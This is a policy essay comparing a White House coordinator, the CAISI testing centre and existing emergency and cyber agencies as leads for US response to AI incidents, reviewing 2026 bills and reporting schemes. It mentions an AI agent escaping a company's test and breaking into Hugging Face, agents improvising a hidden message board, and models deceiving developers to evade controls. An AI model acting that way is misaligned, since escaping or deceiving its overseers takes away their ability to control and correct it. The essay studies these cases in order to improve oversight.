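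In autumn 2014 Ebola was spreading quickly in West Africa, a patient had died of it in the United States, and the disease had spread from person to person on American soil for the first time. On 17 October Obama made Ron Klain the White House Ebola Response Coordinator. Klain was a lawyer who worked for an investment group and had no medical career. The White House's *President Obama Names Ron Klain to Coordinate the U.S. Response to Ebola* (2014) cited his time as chief of staff to two vice presidents, his experience running complex government operations and his good relations with Congress.

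Klain worked within the existing NSC system, reporting to Lisa Monaco, the homeland security adviser, and Susan Rice, the national security adviser. A Pentagon briefing note, *Deputies Committee (DC) Meeting on Ebola Response* (2014), lists him as the NSC's participant in a 90-minute meeting on 28 October with officials from the defence secretary's office and the Joint Staff. The note also describes a military medical team of 30 people, including five infectious-disease doctors and 20 nurses. The Department of Health and Human Services had asked for help, and the defence secretary had verbally approved the team on Sunday 19 October.

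That approval came two days after Klain's appointment, and the note does not credit him with it, but it does show the resources a coordinator can draw on. The White House had no nurses to send, but the health department could say what it needed and the military could supply it. In West Africa, a Disaster Assistance Response Team, a group of specialists that the US foreign-aid agency sends to emergencies, did much of the coordination. Widner's *Responding to Global Health Crises* is about that team.

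Klain had agreed to serve for only 130 days (Quinn, *Ebola Czar to Leave White House in February*, 2014). In *Statement by the President on the Departure of Ron Klain* (White House, 2015), Obama recalled that public fear had peaked in October and that some people had doubted the choice of Klain, whom he praised as an effective and tireless manager. Klain later wrote in a commentary for the AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, that the effort had helped save hundreds of thousands of lives in West Africa and left American hospitals better prepared for another epidemic.

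These judgements come from Obama, who made the appointment, and Klain, who held the job. There was no second Ebola response without a czar for comparison, and hospitals, soldiers, aid workers and West African health workers did most of the work. Klain also admitted that the response started late. Obama created the post only after a death in the United States, so it could not have helped the government prepare for the first case.

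### A deadline and a live crisis

Koskinen's council had a fixed deadline, which made the work harder to postpone with each passing month, and engineers knew what the fault was and how to repair it. An AI coordinator has no such deadline, because nobody knows when a serious incident will happen or which system will cause it. There may also be no tested fix for an agent that resists control.

Klain, by contrast, had the advantage of an emergency that was already on television. Cabinet secretaries had good reason to return his calls, and an official who refused to lend doctors would have had to explain why. It would be much harder to get secretaries to spend a day rehearsing for an AI emergency that might never happen.

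The Ebola czar helped manage a successful response, but the review afterward showed that the country still had to prepare for the next epidemic. The White House began the review in February 2015 with 26 departments and agencies, and it produced a 73-page document with 21 findings and recommendations on what had gone well and badly. Its author, Christopher Kirchhoff, later wrote in Majalla that people involved in the response knew the American and international systems might collapse in a worse outbreak.

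The two cases support putting someone near the president once an emergency has begun or when a known deadline is approaching. They provide little evidence about whether a White House office can keep planning through several quiet years. This matters for AI because a coordinator appointed after an incident starts would have to spend the first days finding out whom to call at each company.

### Objections and replies

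White House offices are small. The president's budget gives ONCD 85 full-time employees and would cut its funding by $3 million, according to Frazier, although its job covers the whole government. An AI office of similar size could not reconstruct what thousands of agents had done inside a company's network. Supporters reply that it should instead ask CAISI or the NSA for engineers, much as the health department asked the Pentagon for doctors and nurses. This is a good answer as long as the agencies have people to lend. CISA might have few to spare after its staff losses, and a White House coordinator cannot quickly hire more for it.

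In an early test of what coordination can do, Mengesha and colleagues imagined four kinds of AI crisis and rated government capabilities for responding to each: loss of control, biological weapons, cyberattacks, and a small group using AI to seize power. Mobilising institutions to act together, at home and internationally, ranked near the top under most of the rules they tried. But when they counted only actions that would stop a crisis outright without serious harm to others, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing the AI system where people were using it. They rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and treat the ranking as tentative. Still, the result fits common sense, since a coordinator is useful in nearly every crisis but someone else usually has to be able to shut the system down.

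A second worry is that wars and hostage crises will leave NSC staff too little time for planning. Wasil proposes an office with its own staff and a duty to hold drills, so that preparation is somebody's main job. Egan and colleagues would use regular reports to Congress to keep their working group active. A reporting deadline could create a little of the pressure that Koskinen faced from the fixed Y2K date. But the reports might lead to no action unless members of Congress follow up with hearings.

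The hardest problem is that the office depends on one person's interest. Horizon describes power in the White House as somewhat informal and quick to shift. In spring 2026, Trump withdrew a draft order on AI and cybersecurity hours before the planned signing, reportedly at the urging of David Sacks, who had already left the post of AI and crypto czar. Frazier writes that neither the National Cyber Director nor the treasury secretary had advance notice. Sacks therefore seems to have had more influence over the decision than the National Cyber Director, whose White House office Congress had created to handle cybersecurity.

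Frazier proposes writing the coordinator's primary responsibility into law, so that less depends on personalities. The coordinator could then cite the statute in disputes with other departments, but the law would help less with the president, who could still listen to someone else. Supporters of a White House office can fairly answer that every arrangement has this weakness, since a president who ignores a White House adviser is unlikely to pay more attention to an outside agency.

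An agency outside the president's office could also have some of the same access. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists proposed an enlarged CAISI that would stay in the Commerce Department but send emergency assessments directly to the president. Its warnings would bypass the department's hierarchy and stay with the engineers who understood them. But the centre would still need someone at the White House to turn those warnings into instructions for the Pentagon, the FBI and everyone else.

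## The case for a technical agency in a civilian department

If an AI agent escapes from a test, the president will want to know whether it can copy itself to other machines and whether the company's fix will hold. Only people who have spent months testing such models can answer quickly. Supporters of a technical agency would therefore give the lead to the testers. In the United States that means CAISI in the Commerce Department, which Egan and colleagues chose as their lead agency on AI risks.

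Supporters also expect a company to tell a civilian tester more than it would tell a regulator or a spy agency. A regulator that learns of a dangerous flaw may fine the company or order it to stop. The company may also worry that the NSA, whose work includes hacking foreign computers, will want to exploit the flaw. A testing centre that cannot punish anyone gives a company less reason to hold back, and the company gets expert feedback in return. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Companies have signed testing agreements with CAISI, but they have also worked with the NSA. Both agencies now take voluntary reports of control incidents, which may eventually show whether companies tell one more than the other.

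A civilian agency should also last longer than a White House team, because a new president replaces most of the White House staff while a department's engineers mostly stay. NIST, which houses CAISI, has been part of the federal government since 1901.

### CAISI under two presidents

The Biden administration founded the centre as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026.

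Lutnick removed "safety" from the centre's name, but much of its work continued. In *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, two unnamed sources described the centre as testing and studying frontier models just as it had under Biden. This is some evidence that a technical unit can survive a change of president, even when the new administration dislikes the old one's approach to AI.

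CAISI depends on voluntary agreements, under which a company lets it examine a model and receives its assessment. The partners have included Google, Microsoft and xAI, though in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the details of those three agreements from its website without explanation. CAISI also tests foreign models. It is nominally responsible for coordinating federal agencies on AI risks, so it already has a version of the role that others want to give to the White House. But no law assigns it any of these tasks, and neither companies nor other agencies have to follow its recommendations.

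Its leadership has changed much more than its work. In April 2026 the White House removed its director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer reported that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. Chris Fall took over but had left by late July, as had Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, who had earlier led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. An acting head then ran the centre.

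These departures weaken the claim that a civilian department protects technical work from politics. The president's staff could remove the director of a small unit two levels down in the Commerce Department as easily as they could dismiss a White House adviser. The engineers' jobs were more secure than the director's, but a team with few senior experts can lose much of its ability when one or two of them leave.

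CAISI's results are also mixed. It tested one of Anthropic's models days before the administration took the model offline, but its findings seem to have had little influence on that decision. In their 2026 safety reports for several leading models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited Britain's equivalent body with finding flaws but did not credit CAISI with finding any. The evidence that incident response needs skilled testers is stronger than the evidence that CAISI has enough of them.

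In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, raised the same concern about a blueprint for federal regulation. The blueprint would make companies pass a testing gate that depends on CAISI. The institute pointed out that the gate would work only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model.

### What the bills would change

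Members of Congress have mostly accepted that the job belongs in the Commerce Department, but they disagree about whether the office there should advise companies or regulate them. In 2024, Senator Mitt Romney introduced a bill to create a regulator in the department, called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. It would have overseen frontier models, some advanced chips and companies that rent out computing power.

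The proposals from 2026 range from a law that would change little to one that would put government testers inside AI companies.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Who would check the models | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | A centre inside NIST | The centre, if companies agree | No new power |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | A new under secretary of commerce | Private organisations with a federal licence | The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order |
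| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in Commerce | Independent organisations | The regulator could refuse to approve a release |
| SAFE AI Act | CAISI and the commerce secretary | Government evaluators inside the companies | The secretary could block a release or order an emergency halt |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | The Commerce Department | Private evaluators who certify themselves | The department could ask a federal court for an order |

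#### H.R. 9363 and the Great American AI Act

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is the most modest of these bills. The text before the House Science Committee (2026) would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The committee approved the bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre would mostly continue CAISI's current work, but a later commerce secretary could not abolish it without Congress. This protection might also help it recruit people who don't want to join an office that could soon disappear. Companies could still choose whether to report incidents to it.

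The bill grew out of a much larger draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. The draft would have taken CAISI out of NIST. According to a summary from Trahan's office, it would have placed the centre within the Commerce Department under a director appointed by the secretary. Nextgov reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) that CAISI would have studied national security risks and monitored foreign competitors as well as writing voluntary guidance.

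The draft would also have made large developers report critical safety incidents to the government. Unlike the state laws, it would have covered incidents that caused no injury or damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. CAISI would have licensed private auditors, known as independent verification organisations. The largest developers would have had to hire one, but could have ignored its recommendations.

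Eight House committees might have claimed jurisdiction over a bill that broad, so its drafters split it. H.R. 9363 went to the Science Committee, and the rules for frontier developers became a separate bill.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Act would direct incident reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

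The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe.

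The bill does not count the last of these if it happens during a test designed to provoke deception, but it makes no such exception for loss of control. So OpenAI would probably have had to report the July escape, which California's law did not cover.

It is much less clear that the government could have stopped the test. Under the bill, the commerce secretary could restrict a model's development, release or internal use, but only if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also be helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control. The OpenAI agents had escaped control and broken into another company, but the secretary would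 still have had to show that harm on this scale was imminent.

An emergency order would work in two stages. A provisional order would last 45 days. The secretary would have to warn the company first and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too close to wait. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in federal court. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million a day.

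The emergency procedure would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would settle which agency should act, but it would make the country dependent on one cabinet secretary. If the secretary hesitated, no other department could order a halt on the same grounds.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the under secretary 180 days to write rules for companies' safety plans and for auditors. Large developers would have at least a year to publish their plans and hire someone to check their compliance. The sponsors' summary gives no waiting period for emergency orders.

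The July bill does not mention CAISI, so the under secretary would have to build a new office while the government's existing testers worked elsewhere in the same department. The secretary would choose the under secretary without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. Trahan's revision, released in summary on 19 November, would instead create an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. Senators could then question nominees about AI before confirming them, but the post might be empty while the Senate decided.

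The revision would also widen incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would let states keep stricter laws, whereas the July version would have blocked new state rules on incident reporting and audits. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described them, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

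#### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two stronger bills followed within weeks. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and describes this as making formal what the Trump administration already does. The requirement would give officials time to examine a model before the public uses it, but it would not by itself have stopped OpenAI from testing the unreleased model involved in the July attack.

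The SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Evaluators at OpenAI might have learned in May about the agents' improvised message board. The bill would also require companies to report incidents and would provide for fines and "targeted emergency authority" to stop a dangerous model, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

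CAISI would gain a power that no other federal office has. It could limit how quickly a company's models improve, or the computing power and other resources used to develop them, and it could require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary order emergency halts almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after enactment. Until then, the secretary could stop a model but might not have the evaluators to judge whether it was dangerous.

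(Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name, which would put NIST in charge of testing and verifying models, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes.)

#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had privately circulated a bill of its own, which Politico published in October. It would also put the Commerce Department in charge, but the department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that the model was dangerous. The judge would give no special weight to the opinions of the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the bill did not also tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety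 first’ approach*).

A court could protect a company from an official with a grudge. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since it has already faced export controls and seen one of its former researchers lose the top job at CAISI. But a hearing takes time, and an AI agent can spread between computers while lawyers prepare their arguments. The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem by letting the secretary act first and giving the company a hearing afterwards.

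None of these bills had passed by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the parts of the Great American AI Act sent to the Science Committee had cleared it by September, but none had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

### A tester or a regulator

The stronger bills weaken one of the arguments for a civilian tester. If companies talk to CAISI because it cannot punish them, they may say less once it can limit their research. Instead of relying on goodwill, the SAFE AI Act would use on-site inspectors, and the July FRONTIER Act would impose fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to report. Both bills could get the government more information than a voluntary agreement would, but engineers might have a lawyer check what they write before they send it.

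Separating the two jobs could keep some of the goodwill. CAISI could test models and help companies during incidents, while another office in the Commerce Department issued orders and fines. The July FRONTIER Act comes close to this because it leaves CAISI unchanged. But companies would know that the two offices shared a boss, so Congress would probably need to limit what the testers could pass on, except in emergencies.

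The bills also differ on whether the government should do the testing itself. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent organisations, which could hire quickly and pay more than the civil service. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that, with only about five frontier companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry. Government testing would also help incident response, because the people who examined a model before release would already work for the agency that has to deal with it when something goes wrong. A private auditor might know the model just as well, but would have no authority to brief the president or direct another agency.

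### The trouble with Commerce

The Commerce Department's main mission is to promote economic growth, and a strict safety office might have to delay the products of some of the country's most valuable companies. The secretary also helps those companies sell abroad, and so may not want to stop one of them.

The department's control of chip exports shows how this could go wrong. Its investigators spent months looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling Nvidia's AI chips to China. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Critics in Congress said Lutnick should have acted earlier.

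But the Nvidia case also suggests that the department may not be the main problem. In December 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, who had become close to Trump. A company with that kind of access to the president could put pressure on any department. The Commerce Department has also restrained AI companies when the administration wanted it to, as with the export controls on Anthropic's models. The people who decide on those controls work in a different part of the department from NIST, which mainly works on measurement and standards.

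H.R. 9363 would leave CAISI in NIST for now but order a study of moving it to another office in the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency within the department. Either change could give CAISI's director a more direct line to the commerce secretary, who would hold the emergency powers under several of the bills, but the conflict with the department's mission would remain.

Transformer reported that some members of the Science Committee have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, War or State Department. Moving it to Energy is the most developed option. That department has experience with national security secrets and has an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme there that would be compulsory for the most powerful models, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push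 federal oversight into frontier AI*. The State Department has expertise in diplomacy, and the War Department in military uses of AI.

But each of these departments has its own interests. Energy uses AI in its research and works with the companies it would have to test. The War Department buys AI and may want some capabilities that a safety tester would call dangerous. Moving the agency there would also lose the benefit of a civilian department, since companies might be as wary of the military as of the NSA. The State Department has little reason to investigate an AI agent that has spread only through American computers.

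Moving the centre out of NIST would take its staff away from testing while they obtained new security clearances, computers and agreements with companies, and some might leave. NIST also still has backing in the Senate, where Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed in October that NIST write the safety standards for the most dangerous AI systems (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

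Transformer wrote that the centre was unlikely to leave NIST soon. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told the site that interest in strengthening it might grow suddenly after "some scary thing happens". If Congress waits for such an event, the centre may have to reorganise during the emergency it is supposed to help manage.

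## The case for existing security and emergency agencies

People caught in an AI catastrophe might know only that the power was off, the hospitals were full or their bank's computers had stopped working, and not that AI was the cause. The United States already has agencies that respond to blackouts, outbreaks and cyberattacks, with round-the-clock operations centres, legal powers and rehearsed plans. People who would give these agencies the lead argue that a hospital without electricity needs the same generator whether a storm, a foreign hacker or an AI agent cut the supply. A new AI office would still have to ask the existing agencies for that generator.

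These agencies can also use some of their powers quickly. In 2024 CISA gave civilian federal agencies two days to disconnect a remote-access product after its supplier disclosed a critical flaw, as CNAS recounts. But CISA's directives do not cover military or intelligence systems, and they apply to a private company only where it runs systems for the government. CISA therefore could not use one to switch off an agent on an AI company's own computers.

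### All-hazards planning

All-hazards planning starts from the effects of a disaster instead of its cause. A flood, an earthquake and a cyberattack can each leave a town without water, so officials write one plan for supplying water and add details for particular hazards. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA, 2024), part of Homeland Security, applied this idea to cyber incidents in a guide developed with CISA. Local emergency managers should know whom to call and have a plan for the effects, which the guide treats as central to their job "regardless of hazard type".

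The National Incident Management System (NIMS) gives police forces, fire departments, hospitals and federal agencies the same job titles, terms and procedures, so people who have never met can work together. At the scene, an incident commander sets the objectives, and separate sections under the commander handle operations, planning, logistics and finance. When several agencies share legal responsibility, their senior officers form a unified command and agree on one set of objectives, but each agency keeps authority over its own staff.

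Local officials normally respond first and call the state when they need more help. The governor can then ask the president for federal aid. A 2003 presidential directive, HSPD-5, made the secretary of homeland security the main federal official for managing domestic incidents. Under the National Response Framework, a different department coordinates each kind of federal help. For example, the Energy Department handles power restoration, and the Department of Health and Human Services handles medical care.

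### The national cyber incident response plan

Cyberattacks have their own response plan. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) is a draft revision of the 2016 plan, which had not been substantively updated since its release. According to CNAS, the government had still not finalized the revision by November 2025.

The draft divides the work into four parts. CISA helps victims protect their systems, while the Justice Department and the FBI pursue whoever is responsible. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. The organisation under attack runs its own recovery, usually without government involvement if it is a private company.

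Since 2016, federal agencies have rated cyber incidents from 0 to 5 by their likely effect on public safety, national security, the economy and other national interests.

| Level | Likely effect | Response under the draft plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | None that matters, or nobody has confirmed the event | Routine work |
| 1, low | Harm is unlikely | Routine work |
| 2, medium | Harm is possible | Some of the plan's coordinating groups may become involved |
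| 3, high | Demonstrable harm is likely | The event counts as a "significant cyber incident", and the full plan normally applies |
| 4, severe | Significant harm is likely | As for level 3 |
| 5, emergency | Essential services, the stability of the government or people's lives are in imminent danger | As for level 3 |

The Cyber Response Group, which the White House runs, chooses the level by consensus. If its members disagree, the NSC decides. From level 3 upwards, the government can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary team that includes CISA, the FBI, intelligence officials and the departments responsible for the affected industries. It did so after the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which hackers reached federal agencies through a software update. The team refers disputes it cannot settle back to the Cyber Response Group, which can ask the Deputies Committee for guidance.

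The existing system already depends on the White House to settle disputes. Supporters of this approach would keep the White House in that role and leave daily operations to the agencies.

### How an AI-caused blackout would pass through the system

Imagine that an agent escapes from a company's test, enters the control systems of several electricity companies and cuts off power in two states.

1. The electricity companies see the fault and call CISA, the FBI or the Energy Department, which looks after risks to their industry.
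2. CISA and the others pool their evidence. CISA can also convene companies through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership for planning and sharing information. If somebody recognises the agent, CISA could bring in its developer.
3. The Cyber Response Group sets the severity level. A blackout that endangered hospital patients in two states would probably rate a 4 or 5.
4. A coordination group forms. CISA helps the electricity companies remove the agent, the FBI traces where it came from, and intelligence officials check whether a foreign government is behind it.
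5. A second coordination group, under HSPD-5, deals with the blackout itself. The cyber plan covers only the computers, so generators, shelters and traffic lights belong to this second group.
6. If money runs short, the homeland security secretary can declare a significant incident and open a special response fund. The declaration lapses after 120 days unless the secretary renews it.
7. Once the emergency is over, the chair of the Cyber Response Group orders a review, with a report due within 30 days.

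Most of these steps would work even if nobody knew that the intruder was an AI system. But the quickest way to stop it might be to shut down the computers it was running on. The plan is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government and gives no one the power to order such a shutdown.

### CISA's exercises and the CNAS recommendations

CISA has tried to adapt these arrangements to AI. In June 2024 it held an exercise in Reston with the FBI, the NSA and companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, with observers from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes an attempt to look beyond conventional cyber incidents. Participants examined how companies would handle a multi-stage AI incident and what information those companies could usefully give the government.

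A second exercise, in September 2024, tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of essential services that were adopting AI. CISA published the final *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. An opinion piece in CyberScoop highlighted the playbook's checklist of information for companies to share, from first detection to technical analysis. Companies that use the checklist could save investigators time, but sharing remains voluntary.

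CNAS recommended building on this work through regular exercises led by CISA, with CAISI and the AI companies supplying technical knowledge. It also suggested putting AI companies through adversarial readiness tests, much as regulators stress-test banks. Under its proposal, the companies would join Homeland Security's planned centre for sharing information about AI threats, because they often have little experience working with essential services or government.

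Federal playbooks would also need a broader definition of an AI incident. CNAS proposed one that covers attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse of AI that endanger essential services or national security. The third category would include some events with no outside attacker.

To investigate AI incidents, CNAS proposed a board modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts inside Homeland Security. In a 2024 report, the Cyber Safety Review Board blamed a breach of Microsoft's cloud services on avoidable errors by the company. But its members worked part-time, it could not compel companies to hand over evidence, and it completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. The AI board CNAS proposed would have full-time members and subpoena power.

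These recommendations only partly support the case for existing agencies, since CNAS would use CISA's exercises, contacts and playbooks but leave the lead on AI risks to CAISI.

### A 24-hour reporting rule

All of these plans depend on someone alerting the government in time. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes making such alerts compulsory. The three-phase scheme copies rules that the United States already applies to aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research.

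In the first phase, a company writes a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. The company might claim, for instance, that the model cannot help someone without hacking skills to attack a power station. An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the document. Staff would check each event against those claims instead of guessing whether it could plausibly lead to a disaster.

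The second phase starts when the company discovers an incident. It must tell a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. If the danger continues, the agency coordinates containment.

In the third phase, the agency looks for the cause. It can demand records and access to the model, and it can require all relevant companies to improve their security, including those that had no part in the incident.

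Each phase has precedents. Nuclear plants must report some events within an hour and others within 24 hours, depending on severity. They must also report failures of backup safety equipment, even when no accident follows. Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically modified organism escapes containment. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident, and the Federal Aviation Administration can turn the lessons into binding rules, as it did when it required reinforced cockpit doors after the 11 September attacks.

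Ortega works through a case in which a criminal uses an AI model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The event counts as an incident because the developer had claimed that its safeguards would prevent this. The developer calls the agency six hours after discovering the incident. The agency warns the grid operator and passes the criminal's details to the police. Twenty days later, it begins examining how the criminal got past the safeguards. It then requires developers to test their models against similar tricks.

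A company could reduce the number of incidents it must report under the scheme by making fewer claims, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each document before release. As written, the scheme also covers only public models, so it would probably have missed the unreleased research model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Ortega notes that it could extend to models that companies use internally.

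Ortega does not name the agency, but the precedents suggest splitting the work. Nuclear plants report to a specialist regulator that knows how reactors work, while the governor of Pennsylvania announced a partial evacuation during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A system for AI incidents could likewise send the first report to technical specialists and leave shelters and evacuations to emergency managers.

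### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress has already told Homeland Security and FEMA to assess dangers that could seriously set back human civilisation or cause human extinction over the next 30 years. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, part of that year's defence bill, lists pandemics, nuclear war and threats from emerging technologies among these dangers. It also called for a strategy to meet civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe and an exercise to test that strategy.

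RAND carried out the assessment for the department and published it in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It examined AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, and rapid climate change. All-hazards planners have good reason to treat these dangers together, since several could interrupt food, power and medical care across a whole country.

The act gives FEMA a reason to plan for an AI catastrophe, but no power over AI companies and no engineers who can examine a model. It is most useful after prevention has failed. A plan for feeding a city without electricity would help survivors whatever caused the blackout, and FEMA is better suited to write that plan than an AI testing centre.

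### The Energy Department or the NSA

Some proposals would assign the role to an agency with more scientific or intelligence expertise than Homeland Security. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a compulsory testing programme. Developers could not release models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations without taking part, and those that broke the rules would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

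The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so its scientists can judge a model's knowledge of classified subjects that a private tester may not be allowed to discuss. Its National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic since early 2024 to assess models for nuclear risks. The department also keeps teams ready for nuclear emergencies and already coordinates the restoration of electricity, which makes it a strong candidate to handle incidents involving weapons or the power grid. It could help much less if an AI agent took over a bank's payment system. Another limitation is that the bill is mainly about testing models before release.

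The NSA has some of the government's best hackers and access to foreign intelligence that would help identify who was behind an attack. It can also require security measures on the government's national-security systems, which CISA cannot do. Under the June 2026 order, it already tests how well AI models can hack. If a foreign military used AI in an attack, the NSA might understand the danger before anyone else.

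But the NSA is a military intelligence agency, and most victims of an AI incident would be civilians. A town's water company needs advice it can share with its staff and contractors, but the NSA's best information is often classified. The draft cyber plan makes CISA responsible for helping civilian victims and puts US Cyber Command in charge of military networks. Giving the NSA the overall lead would reverse that arrangement for the sake of one kind of incident.

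### Plans written for outside attackers

Some existing plans fit incidents caused by a misbehaving model better than others. The cyber plan's definition of a cyber incident does not require a human attacker, so it would cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

Existing response plans are difficult to apply to AI incidents. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) are written for civilian federal agencies, so they would not govern an AI company, and the incident playbook applies to confirmed or suspected malicious activity. Under the national plan, the FBI's role is to identify "threat actors", disrupt them and help prosecute them. If a company's AI agent acted without instructions, there may be nobody to arrest. Investigators would instead need the agent's transcripts and training records, which are held by a company that may also be a suspect.

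Some AI failures would not look like cyber incidents. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs an exercise in which a data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting fake videos while officials are relying on it to judge a video that could have grave international consequences. No one has broken into a computer, but a wrong answer could contribute to a war. The slides for In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) warn that few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures.

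Emergency agencies also tend to learn of a danger only after it has reached a victim. CNAS (2026) reported a warning from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that companies face less pressure to disclose incidents that stay within their own systems. CISA cannot respond to an AI agent that has taken over part of a developer's research network if the developer does not report it. The local-first structure of emergency management does not help either, because fire departments and governors cannot observe private tests.

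A model can be dangerous before it causes any harm, but The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, points out that no federal plan covers what should happen when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* sketches how CISA could act at that stage. If CISA learned that a model could find flaws in old infrastructure software, it would verify the ability and arrange a priority contract so that operators could use the model to find and patch the flaws before attackers could exploit them. This approach would suit a hacking ability that defenders can also use, but it would be little help with a model that had learned to evade its developer's controls.

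Officials could close many of these gaps by rewriting the plans. They could broaden the definition, give CAISI a seat in the coordination group and list emergency contacts at AI companies without creating a new agency. They would almost certainly need a new law to inspect or stop a private test.

### Whether CISA has the people

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025. MeriTalk reported that the most recent count was 2,389 when the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress that staff were still leaving during a long shutdown of Homeland Security. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) attributed the cuts partly to Trump's anger at a former CISA director who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. That dispute was unrelated to AI, but it helped shrink the workforce that would have to respond to an AI incident.

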